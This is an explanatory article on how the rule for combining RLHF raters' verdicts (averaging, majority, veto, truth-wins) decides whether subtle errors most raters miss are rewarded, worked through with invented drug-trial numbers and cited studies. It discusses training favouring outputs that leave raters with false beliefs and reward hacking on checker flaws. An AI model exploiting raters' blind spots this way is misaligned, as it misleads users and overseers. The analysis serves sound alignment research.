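# How the rule for combining raters' verdicts shapes which deceptive outputs reinforcement learning rewards

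## From raters' verdicts to a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model by having people judge its outputs, then making the outputs they liked more probable. Developers rely on it, and on variants where another AI model does the judging, for work that no program can mark. Work in mathematics and competitive programming can often be checked automatically against a known answer, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an openly released collection of human judgements from the chip maker NVIDIA, that other domains lack such an easy check and still need human feedback.

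Raters disagree, but a training algorithm needs one number per output, so some rule has to combine their verdicts. Almost any sensible rule will penalize an output with an error that every rater sees. Rules differ more on errors that most raters miss, because the reward then depends on how much weight the rule gives to the few who noticed.

### The pipeline, step by step

The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. Developers usually start with a pretrained model that has been fine-tuned on example answers, give it a prompt, and sample two outputs.

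A rater's verdict can be a yes or no on one output, but in most pipelines raters say which of two outputs they prefer, and often how strongly. NVIDIA's raters chose among six grades, from the first response being much better to the second being much better. They could also declare neither response valid, and they wrote a sentence or two justifying their choice. They were encouraged to check facts on the internet but were not allowed to use language models.

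When more than one person judges an item, someone has to combine their verdicts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate step between the raters' work and the reward model.

Training produces far more outputs than people can read, so developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a score r(x, y). From then on the score stands in for the raters. The usual fitting method is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ at

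P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred; a lead of 2.2 points raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 90 per cent. Fitting the network means choosing the parameters that minimize the sum, over all recorded pairs, of log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))), where y⁺ is the output that the rater preferred and y⁻ the other one. The formula does not take into account whether either output is true. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth, unlike the labels in a mathematics dataset, and that raters may favour a confident but wrong answer.

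The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the classical objective, which is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here π is the policy, π_base is the model it started from, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, and a larger β permits more drift. In the ideal case, the best policy π*(y | x) is proportional to π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)). If β is 5 and a misleading answer scores one point above an honest one, training multiplies the odds of the misleading answer over the honest one by e⁵, or about 148. Halpern and colleagues accordingly warn that aggregation errors that look minor during reward learning can grow during policy optimization.

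(Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, most commonly by direct preference optimization. They still have to combine the verdicts somehow.)

### An error that one rater in ten notices

Suppose a model summarizes a ten-page report on a drug trial. The summary is fluent and confident, and every sentence is correct except one, which gives the share of patients with serious side effects as 4 per cent. A table in the report gives it as 14 per cent. Nine out of ten raters find the summary clear and approve it. The tenth checks the table and flags the summary. A flag is a verdict that an output contains an error.

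The catch rate of a wrong output is the probability that a randomly chosen rater flags it, here 0.1. The false-alarm rate is the same probability for a correct output. If one rater in twenty misreads the table and flags a summary that has the figure right, the false-alarm rate is 0.05. A flag is then only twice as likely on the wrong summary as on the correct one.

The summary with the wrong figure is deceptive only in the sense that it leads raters to a false belief. An accidental error and a deliberate lie both count if raters come away believing the figure is 4 per cent. The extent to which training for approval produces such outputs is disputed, but a pipeline can reward them even if nobody wants it to.

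In a pairwise pipeline, raters choose between two outputs and don't flag errors, so an error shows up only if it affects a rater's preference. If ten raters compared the confident summary with a correct but plainer one, nine might prefer the confident summary. The developers would learn why the tenth rater disagreed only if they also collected written justifications and used them.

### Where verdicts get combined

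The simplest way to combine yes-or-no verdicts from several raters on one output is to take the share who approve. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) write this as A(x, y) = (1/n) Σ uᵢ(x, y), where uᵢ is 1 if rater i accepts the output and 0 otherwise. They had three people in Malaysia judge each response and counted two approvals as a majority. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two responses had a majority, so a procedure that keeps only the top response discards others that most raters accepted. The paper studies legitimate differences of opinion rather than rater error, but the same kind of information is lost in both cases.

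In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts compare each pair of long research reports and took the majority vote as the label. Reviewers and an AI verifier had already removed reports with evident factual errors, so any factual error left in a pair was one that the screening had missed.

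NVIDIA's more elaborate procedure assigns three to five raters to each item. Any one rater can remove the item from the dataset by judging that neither response is valid. For the remaining items, the developers keep the three scores that are closest together, discard the item if those differ by more than two points, and otherwise average the three and round. If one rater finds a serious error and votes −3 while the others vote +2, the objection never reaches the reward model. The developers drop the −3 as an outlier when there are four or five raters, and discard the whole item when there are three.

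Coyne thinks a binary label may be defensible for questions of fact. The reasoning is that of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. The drug summary doesn't meet that condition, since each rater is wrong nine times in ten.

Often only one person judges each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses a dataset with four annotations per comparison but keeps only one, chosen at random, to imitate typical RLHF data collection. One of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had a single labeler for most comparisons.

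The reward model combines raters' verdicts even though nobody has deliberately aggregated them at this point. It gives each output one score regardless of who judged it, so when raters disagree about similar outputs, the best-fitting score lies somewhere between their verdicts. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, examined the loss functions of several major openly documented pipelines and concluded that training proceeds as if it averaged the verdicts. Developers in those pipelines also collect graded feedback and then reduce it to two or three values. A rater who marks the drug summary far below its rival because the key figure is wrong can then have no more influence on the reward than one who dislikes its tone.

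*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that Bradley–Terry fitting implicitly combines "hidden context", meaning whatever influenced a verdict but is missing from the record, by a voting rule called Borda count. In the RLHF setting, an output's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues present the result for an idealized case with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model. They add that many prominent pipelines first reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice. The fitted ranking then follows Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities an output wins. This discards the dissent of one rater in ten, which the Borda score would still reflect.

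The averaging covers more than differences between people. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that the training signal is an average over the states raters were in when they judged, so a strained rater's label counts the same as a rested one's. The result is also not an average of how much each person cares, because a single choice shows which option a person prefers but little about how strongly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that data with one comparison per user cannot recover a population's average utility.

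**Several reward models or reward signals.** Developers can also combine scores after the fitting. In one of its datasets, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* treats each of several reward models as a synthetic annotator and calculates the fraction of them that score one response above the other. Lv and colleagues instead combine scores on different criteria. They train a model to write a marking scheme for each research question, have an AI judge score a report on every item, and use the weighted average as the reward. With this kind of average, high scores on some items can make up for failure on others. If accuracy were one of ten equally weighted items, a report that scored 0 on accuracy and 1 on everything else would still earn a reward of 0.9.

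**A panel of AI judges.** *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book, describes the basic technique, LLM-as-a-judge, in which developers give a language model judging instructions, a question and two answers, and the model chooses between them. A panel of several such judges needs a rule for combining their verdicts, just as a group of people does. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used the majority label of four AI judges and, separately, of three human raters, but only to check results after training. AI judges also differ in how strictly they score. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave scores 1.5 to 2 times as high as those of Claude 4 Sonnet. If both had the same pass mark, Gemini would approve some work that Claude flags.

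### What the agreement figures leave out

Most major RLHF papers give no statistics on agreement among raters in their methods sections, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Developers also differ in how they select raters. As Coyne recounts, for its 2022 InstructGPT project OpenAI screened out, as a soft rule, raters who agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. In a project the same year, Anthropic's researchers did not filter raters by agreement and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

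The available recent figures vary widely. In Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), graders disagreed on about 20 to 30 per cent of the preference data, mostly on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students labelling 300 Chinese-language samples agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time, and AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time.

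Other projects report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, but they measured it after filtering out outlying scores and contested items, and they attribute part of the result to that filtering. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports kappas of 0.39 to 0.52 between pairs of its three graders, who judged whether a response agreed with the user inappropriately, a task closer to flagging.

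Expertise does not guarantee better agreement. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts and found intraclass correlations, another measure of reliability, between 0.087 and 0.295, below the customary minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. People also sometimes change their own verdicts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of them.

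Some of this disagreement is noise, and some is about taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most of the disagreements they examined to underspecified tasks and to response style. None of these figures is a catch rate, and a reassuring figure is compatible with a very low catch rate. If ten raters judge the drug summary and only one flags it, 36 of the 45 pairs of raters agree. That is 80 per cent, about the level that *TaP* reports for its human annotators, but nearly all of that agreement is between raters who missed the same error. Across a whole set of such summaries, chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, so kappa would fall just below zero. A developer looking at that number could easily mistake the one careful rater's verdicts for noise.

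A majority rule approves an output if more than half of its raters do, so the summary usually passes. Averaging the verdicts lowers its reward by about a tenth. A veto rule rejects the summary if one rater, or some set minority, flags it, but will also reject some correct summaries. A truth-wins rule rejects a summary on a single objection, but only if someone checks the objection and upholds it. The last step of the pipeline will multiply whichever errors the rule leaves rewarded.

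## How each rule converts a catch rate into a reward

Suppose n raters judge one output independently, and each flags it with probability p, which is the catch rate if the output is wrong and the false-alarm rate if it is correct. Under majority, veto and truth-wins rules, the output earns 1 if the panel approves it and 0 if not. Under averaging, it earns the share of raters who approve. The reward varies from panel to panel, so the useful quantity is the expected reward R, the average over all panels that could have judged the output. A reward model fitted to many such verdicts would at best learn to predict R.

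### The formulas and their curves

Under averaging, each rater approves with probability 1 − p, so

R = 1 − p.

Five hundred raters give a steadier reward than five, but the average reward is the same for any number of raters, even if they copy one another. It falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1, so each extra percentage point of flags lowers it by 0.01.

A majority rule approves the output if fewer than half of the raters flag it. The probability that exactly j of them do is C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j raters from n. Hence

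R = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j below n/2.

With five raters, the sum runs over zero, one and two flags. The curve is S-shaped and almost flat at the start, because an output must be flagged by three raters to lose the reward, and for small p the chance of that is about 10p³. A flag rate of 10 per cent therefore lowers the reward by less than 1 per cent. The curve is steepest at p = 0.5, where the reward is also 0.5, and adding raters brings it closer to a step at that point.

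*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) applies the same sum to repeated votes by one AI judge on the items of a marking scheme. On about 80 per cent of the items, a single vote was more likely right than wrong, and voting brought the judge close to perfect. On the remaining 20 per cent, its accuracy fell from 10.5 per cent with one vote to 4.4 per cent with five and zero with nine. (The zero is true by construction, since the same nine votes determined which items went into that group.)

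The one rater who notices a problem can easily lose such a vote. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which a panel of three AI judges ruled for or against a claim although the evidence conflicted. All three judges made the mistake in 14 cases, and in the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had flagged the conflict.

A single-flag veto would have stopped those 13 verdicts and let the 14 through. Under this rule an output passes only if every rater approves it, so

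R = (1 − p)ⁿ.

The curve is steepest at the start, where the first percentage point of flags lowers the reward by about n points. With five raters, the reward halves by the time p reaches 0.13. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) applied the rule to AI-written database queries, accepting a query only if every AI judge on the committee called it correct. They chose it because a wrongly accepted query can silently corrupt an analysis, whereas a wrongly rejected one goes to a human reviewer. Reinforcement learning has no such fallback, so if a panel keeps rejecting a correct answer, training makes that answer rarer.

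A softer veto rejects an output only if at least k raters flag it, so R is the same binomial sum as for majority, taken over every j below k. With five raters, k = 1 gives the single-flag veto and k = 3 gives majority rule. For small p, the reward falls by about 5p for k = 1, 10p² for k = 2 and 10p³ for k = 3. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses k = 1 and k = 16 on panels of 16 AI judgments. Pessimistic voting (k = 1) rejects a solution if any judgment rejects it, and optimistic voting (k = 16) rejects it only if all of them do.

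Under a truth-wins rule a flag has no effect until someone checks the objection behind it. Write u for the chance that an adjudicator upholds an objection to this particular output. Each rater then sinks the output with probability pu, and

R = (1 − pu)ⁿ.

The rule is a single-flag veto when the adjudicator upholds every flag (u = 1), and it passes every output when the adjudicator upholds none (u = 0). For values of u in between, the curve is the veto curve stretched horizontally by a factor of 1/u. At u = 0.1, an output that all five raters flag still has an expected reward of 0.59.

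Psychologists have long used similar arithmetic for groups solving puzzles. *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* (Hoppe, 1962) tested a model by Lorge and Solomon in which groups solve more problems than individuals only because they have more members. If each person has a chance s of finding the solution, at least one of n people finds it with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The same formula gives the probability that a truth-wins panel rejects an output if s is each rater's chance of raising an objection that is upheld.

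Every formula except the one for averaging assumes that raters err independently, but they often don't. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges reached 72 per cent accuracy by majority vote, compared with the roughly 94 per cent predicted for judges who err independently.

### Four answers about one drug trial

In the invented drug report from before, 14 per cent of patients had serious side effects. Suppose a policy gives one of four answers when someone asks about the drug's safety.

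- The precise correct answer gives the figure as 14 per cent. One rater in ten misreads the table and flags it. (This is twice the false-alarm rate supposed earlier.)
- The subtle error gives the figure as 4 per cent, and one rater in ten catches it.
- The obvious error claims that no patient had any side effects. Six raters in ten flag it.
- The vague answer says that some patients had side effects. This is true, and only one rater in fifty objects.

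Five raters judge each answer, and they judge only whether it contains an error. Under the truth-wins rule, an adjudicator upholds valid objections 90 per cent of the time and invalid ones 10 per cent of the time. To keep things simple, every objection to a wrong answer is valid and every objection to a correct one is invalid. So u is 0.9 for the two wrong answers and 0.1 for the two correct ones. The formulas give these expected rewards:

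| Answer | Flag rate | Averaging | Majority | Single veto | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise correct | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.991 | 0.590 | 0.951 |
| Subtle error | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.991 | 0.590 | 0.624 |
| Obvious error | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.317 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Vague | 0.02 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.990 |

The precise answer and the subtle error earn identical rewards under averaging, majority and veto. Only truth wins separates them.

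### Why counting flags cannot separate them

No cleverer way of counting would help. Suppose a rule looks only at how many of the n raters flagged an output, and call the reward for j flags g(j). The function g can be anything: a line, a step, a threshold at two flags, a formula with bonuses for unanimity. The expected reward is

R = Σ g(j) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to n.

This expression depends on the output only through p. If a wrong answer and a correct one both have p = 0.10, their expected rewards are therefore equal for every g and every n. A million raters would measure the 10 per cent flag rate very accurately, but developers still couldn't tell which answer was wrong.

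The proof applies only to rules that ignore who raised each flag, so it doesn't cover a rule that gives more weight to a rater known to check tables. It also requires the two answers to produce the same distribution of flag counts, which equal flag rates guarantee only if the raters are independent.

Asking raters how confident they are may not help either. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) construct an example in which ideally rational respondents are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. On both questions, two thirds of respondents vote yes with two-thirds confidence, and the rest vote no with five-sixths confidence. The right answer is no for Philadelphia, since the capital is Harrisburg, and yes for Columbia. A method that uses only votes and confidences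 receives the same input both times, so it must get one of the questions wrong.

*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2023) cites the more general result that even an infinite crowd's beliefs about a question do not reveal the answer without very strong assumptions about how people's evidence relates to the truth.

Additional information can break the tie. Prelec and colleagues ask each person to predict how others will vote, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. When the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, while people who don't know expect nearly everyone to agree with them. "No" therefore gets more votes than the crowd predicts. Across 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors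 than majority voting.

A truth-wins rule also uses the content of each objection. The rater who flags the subtle error and the rater who misread the table can both point to the table, but it supports only the first. Raters flag the two answers at the same rate p, but the adjudicator upholds their objections at different rates u, so (1 − pu)ⁿ is different for each answer. If the adjudicator couldn't tell valid objections from invalid ones and upheld both equally often, the rewards would be equal again.

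*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) offers some evidence that judging answers by their content can identify a correct answer even when it is outnumbered. In the study, an AI judge ranked sets of eight candidate answers. When the correct answer was present but less common, choosing the judge's top-ranked answer beat majority voting on 54.5 per cent of questions and did worse on 24.5 per cent. When the correct answer was already in the majority, majority voting did better on 17.6 per cent of questions and the judge's top-ranked answer did better on 8.7 per cent.

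### From rewards to shares

How much these rewards matter depends on the last step of the pipeline. Let π₀(y) be the share of answers of type y before training and π(y) the share afterwards. With the KL penalty written out, training maximizes

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Here β multiplies the penalty, as in most papers, so a small β means a weak penalty and more drift. Halpern and colleagues divide the penalty by β instead.

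To find the maximum, add the condition that the shares sum to 1, with a multiplier λ, and set the derivative for each answer to zero:

R(y) − β (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, solving for π(y) gives the optimum stated earlier, now with β in the denominator:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the shares sum to 1. *EXACT* (2026) sets out this derivation and adds that the objective is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as an update on evidence, with the starting model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. On that reading, the policy updates on an approval in the same way whether the raters checked the table or not.

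Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

So the change in the odds between two answers depends only on the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by e, about 2.7, and a difference of 0.3 multiplies them by about 20. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay the same.

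The optimum is an idealization because PPO and GRPO, two widely used training algorithms, only approximate this objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if every output starts with a non-zero share, every output keeps one. By the same formula, an answer the starting model never gives will not appear, however well it would score.

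Suppose the starting model gives the precise answer 30 per cent of the time, the subtle error 20, the obvious error 30 and the vague answer 20. With five raters and β = 0.1, the optimum for each rule is as follows, in per cent:

| Answer | Start | Averaging | Majority | Single veto | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise correct | 30 | 32 | 42 | 6 | 50 |
| Subtle error | 20 | 21 | 28 | 4 | 1 |
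| Obvious error | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague | 20 | 47 | 30 | 90 | 49 |

All four rules nearly eliminate the obvious error, but they differ in what replaces it. Averaging penalizes the error least here relative to the precise answer, but still gives it a reward 0.5 lower. That gap divides the error's odds against the precise answer by about 148, and its share falls to about 0.2 per cent.

Under majority rule, the other three answers all earn a reward close to 1, so they split the 30 percentage points that the fourth answer loses roughly in proportion to their starting shares. The subtle error grows from 20 to 28 per cent, even though no rater prefers it to the precise answer. The vague answer gains slightly more than its proportional share because its reward is 0.008 higher than the precise answer's, which multiplies its odds against the precise answer by 1.09.

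With averaging, that lead becomes 0.08 and the factor becomes 2.2. Most of the lost share goes to the vague answer, which rises to 47 per cent, while the precise answer and the subtle error stay close to their starting shares.

Under the single-flag veto, 41 per cent of panels reject the precise answer but only 10 per cent reject the vague one, because it gives raters so little to object to. The vague answer's lead of 0.31 multiplies its odds by 23 and brings its share to 90 per cent. The subtle error's share falls to 4 per cent, but the precise answer's share falls by the same factor. A developer who tracked only wrong answers would see a great success, since they drop from half of all outputs to 4 per cent.

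The two-flag veto is much milder than it sounds. It gives the precise answer and the subtle error a reward of 0.919 each, and the vague answer 0.996. The shares are 32, 21, 0 and 46 per cent, almost the same as under averaging.

In all these cases the precise answer and the subtle error keep their starting ratio of three to two. Under truth wins, by contrast, the precise answer leads the subtle error by 0.33, which multiplies its odds against the error by 26, and the error falls to 1 per cent. The precise and vague answers then account for nearly all outputs. The vague answer still becomes more common relative to the precise one, because the adjudicator occasionally upholds a rater's misreading of the table. Its lead of 0.04 multiplies its odds against the precise answer by about 1.5.

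This outcome depends on raters objecting to the error itself. If half of the objections to outputs with the subtle error concerned something harmless, and the adjudicator upheld only 10 per cent of those, u would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The subtle error would then account for about 5 per cent of the outputs instead of 1 per cent.

The tie under the counting rules also depends on the flag rates being exactly equal. If the precise answer's false-alarm rate returns to 0.05, every rule favours it over the subtle error. Majority rule improves its odds by a factor of only 1.08, averaging by 1.6, the single-flag veto by 6.3 and truth wins by about 34. A majority of five therefore discards almost all of the information in a real difference between flag rates if both rates are low.

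### A panel that looks good on average

Researchers who study automatic checkers have a standard measure for how well a reward separates right from wrong. Youden's J is the share of correct outputs that the checker approves minus the share of wrong outputs that it approves. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that approves both equally often. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, write the expected reward as

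E[reward] = ρ⁺ + J · r*,

where r* is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and ρ⁺ is the probability that the checker approves a wrong output. Training compares outputs with one another, so the constant ρ⁺ cancels and J is the strength of the remaining signal.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested different values of J by training a language model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs and deliberately corrupting some of the verdicts. A perfect checker raised the model's accuracy by 8.0 percentage points, to 20.8 per cent. At J = 0, where the checker approved half of the right programs and half of the wrong ones, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. At J = −0.1, it fell to 0.16 per cent. Their theory also predicts that when training includes a penalty for drift and J is 0, the share of wrong outputs stays at its starting value.

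That prediction matches the tie in the example. J between the precise answer and the subtle error is 0 under every rule that counts flags, but 0.33 under truth wins.

At the starting shares of the four answers, the majority panel approves 99 per cent of correct answers and 59 per cent of wrong ones, so its J is about 0.41. In Rad and colleagues' model, a positive J drives wrong answers towards extinction if nothing restrains the policy. But the formula with J assumes that the chance of a mistaken verdict depends only on whether the output is right or wrong, and here it also depends on which kind of wrong answer the policy gives. Once the obvious error has gone, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are subtle ones, and the panel's J falls below 0.01.

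Gupta and Joshi describe a similar decline in real checkers. In one study they review, a checker without reference answers rejected 68 per cent of a weaker model's wrong outputs but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's.

They distinguish random verdict errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the response. Random errors mostly slow learning, but with a systematic error, the policy can learn to produce the feature. In another study in the review, a checker wrongly approved answers containing the word "python", and training against it reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. The damage in those experiments tracked the feature's reward advantage multiplied by how often the starting model produced it. Under majority rule, the subtle drug-trial error earns no more reward than the precise answer, so it persists but does not become dominant.

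*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports roughly this result for naturally weak tests of computer programs. The tests approved some wrong programs but still separated right from wrong on average, and training did not amplify the wrong programs in any of three model families. Replacing the tests with stricter ones changed performance on new problems by only 0.2 points. The paper still warns that averages are "the wrong resolution" for checking a reward's quality.

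### More raters or a weaker penalty

The next table shows the shares if developers use fifteen raters instead of five, or keep five and reduce β from 0.1 to 0.02. Each cell lists the precise answer, the subtle error, the obvious error and the vague answer, in that order. Some cells do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Rule | 5 raters, β = 0.1 | 15 raters, β = 0.1 | 5 raters, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
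| Averaging | 32 / 21 / 0 / 47 | 32 / 21 / 0 / 47 | 3 / 2 / 0 / 96 |
| Majority | 42 / 28 / 0 / 30 | 43 / 29 / 0 / 29 | 37 / 25 / 0 / 38 |
| Single veto | 6 / 4 / 0 / 90 | 1 / 0 / 0 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Truth wins | 50 / 1 / 0 / 49 | 33 / 0 / 0 / 67 | 18 / 0 / 0 / 82 |

Adding raters doesn't change the expected reward under averaging. Under majority rule with fifteen raters, an output needs eight flags to fail, which almost never happens to an answer with a flag rate of 0.10 or 0.02. The vague answer therefore loses its small advantage, and the subtle error still earns the same reward as the vague answer. Under the single-flag veto, each extra rater adds another chance of a false alarm. All fifteen raters approve the precise answer only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the vague one.

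Truth wins has a milder version of the same problem. Tripling the panel cuts the subtle error to less than 0.1 per cent of outputs, because at least one rater is more likely to notice the wrong figure. It also triples the number of misreadings that reach the adjudicator, who wrongly upholds one in ten. The precise answer's reward drops from 0.95 to 0.86, while the vague answer's drops only from 0.99 to 0.97. A larger panel therefore needs a stricter adjudicator to keep precise answers from falling further behind vague ones.

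Reducing β magnifies every difference in reward. The change need not be deliberate. Some developers periodically reset the penalty so that it measures drift from the latest model instead of the original one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of such training have the same theoretical optimum as one round with β divided by k. Five rounds at 0.1 would thus lead to the right-hand column. (In the paper's experiments, resets gave better results by the true measure of quality than a lower β did, so the route to the optimum also matters.)

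*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs the starting model can produce. In this example, that is the vague answer under all four rules, because raters flag it least and the precise answer earns no extra reward for including the figure of 14 per cent.

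## What majority approval selects for

In the drug-trial example, training on majority approval nearly eliminated the obvious error but raised the subtle one from 20 to 28 per cent of answers. The numbers are invented, but the argument behind them is general:

1. Raters differ in which errors they can detect.
2. The policy makes some errors that fewer than half of the raters catch.
3. Majority rule gives outputs with those errors almost full reward.
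4. Training moves probability towards outputs with higher rewards.
5. So the errors that most raters catch disappear, and those that remain are mostly errors that most raters miss.

Only observation can show how much raters differ and how often a policy makes errors that most of them miss. The claim that majority approval rewards such errors is a matter of arithmetic, but it requires either a large panel or raters whose chance of catching the error is well below one half. If each of five raters has a 45 per cent chance of catching an error, 41 per cent of panels still reject the output.

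The claim about training holds for the ideal optimum, which real training only approximates. For example, a model that learns to check tables to avoid glaring mistakes may also make fewer subtle ones, and the formula for the optimum doesn't account for that kind of generalization.

There is good evidence that qualified readers miss many major errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic peer review, describes a trial in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and the average number of major errors they found ranged from 2.58 to 3. For the paper with the 2.58 average, at most five of the nine errors can have been caught by half or more of the reviewers, so at least four were each missed by a majority.

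Doctors who check AI-written text have similar trouble. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors. That implies a catch rate of 25 to 35 per cent, although the physicians were editing replies rather than voting on them.

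### When more raters make the verdict worse

The usual defence of majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) states it for an odd number of voters who choose between two options, only one of which is correct. The voters judge independently, and each has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as voters are added. If p is below one half, that chance falls towards 0. If p is exactly one half, adding voters makes no difference.

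Both directions occur because the share of voters who are right settles close to p in a large group. If p is 0.6, about 60 per cent of the group votes correctly and the majority is right. If p is 0.4, only about 40 per cent votes correctly, so the majority is wrong, and adding voters makes a wrong majority more certain.

When the output is wrong, a rater is right to flag it, so p is the catch rate. Suppose the physicians in Biro's simulation had voted on the drafts independently. One physician catches an error 25 to 35 per cent of the time, but a majority of five would catch it only 10 to 24 per cent of the time, and a majority of fifteen 2 to 11 per cent. A developer who hired fourteen more physicians to make the reward more reliable would let more of these errors through. (With AI judges the change would be slower in either direction, because they share errors: in *Agreement Overstates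 Evidence* (2026), ten of them carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.)

Raters who are usually right can still have less than a one-half chance of judging a particular output correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes a voter's general competence, averaged over many questions, from their specific competence on one kind of question. On misleading questions, such as a trial with an honest-seeming witness who lies, even a good judge's specific competence can fall below one half. The entry presents a version of the theorem that allows for this, assuming that voters are competent more often than incompetent and that their votes are independent once the shared evidence is fixed. The majority's overall accuracy still rises with group size, but its limit is the share of questions on which the evidence points the right way, plus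 half the share on which it points neither way.

Suppose each rater is right 90 per cent of the time on four fifths of outputs, and 10 per cent of the time on the remaining fifth, which are misleading. A single rater is right 74 per cent of the time overall, compared with about 80 per cent for a majority vote of a very large panel. But on the misleading outputs, using the panel lowers accuracy from 10 per cent to almost zero.

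In the theorem, the mix of easy and misleading questions stays fixed, but training changes it. This is why the majority panel in the drug-trial example could barely tell right answers from wrong ones once training had removed the obvious error.

### Two specialists on a panel of seven

So far every rater has had the same chance of catching a given error. Suppose instead that a panel has five general readers and two statisticians. A summary of the drug trial claims that the drug reduces deaths, although the trial was too small to support the claim. Both statisticians always see the problem, and the general readers never do.

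The summary gets two flags, but a majority of seven needs four to reject it, so it always passes and earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct summary that nobody flags. The panel has the knowledge needed to reject it, but that knowledge doesn't affect the reward. The same is true of every error that only the statisticians can see, however serious it is. Averaging the verdicts would lower the reward by two sevenths, which, with β = 0.1, would multiply the odds of the correct summary over the wrong one by about 17.

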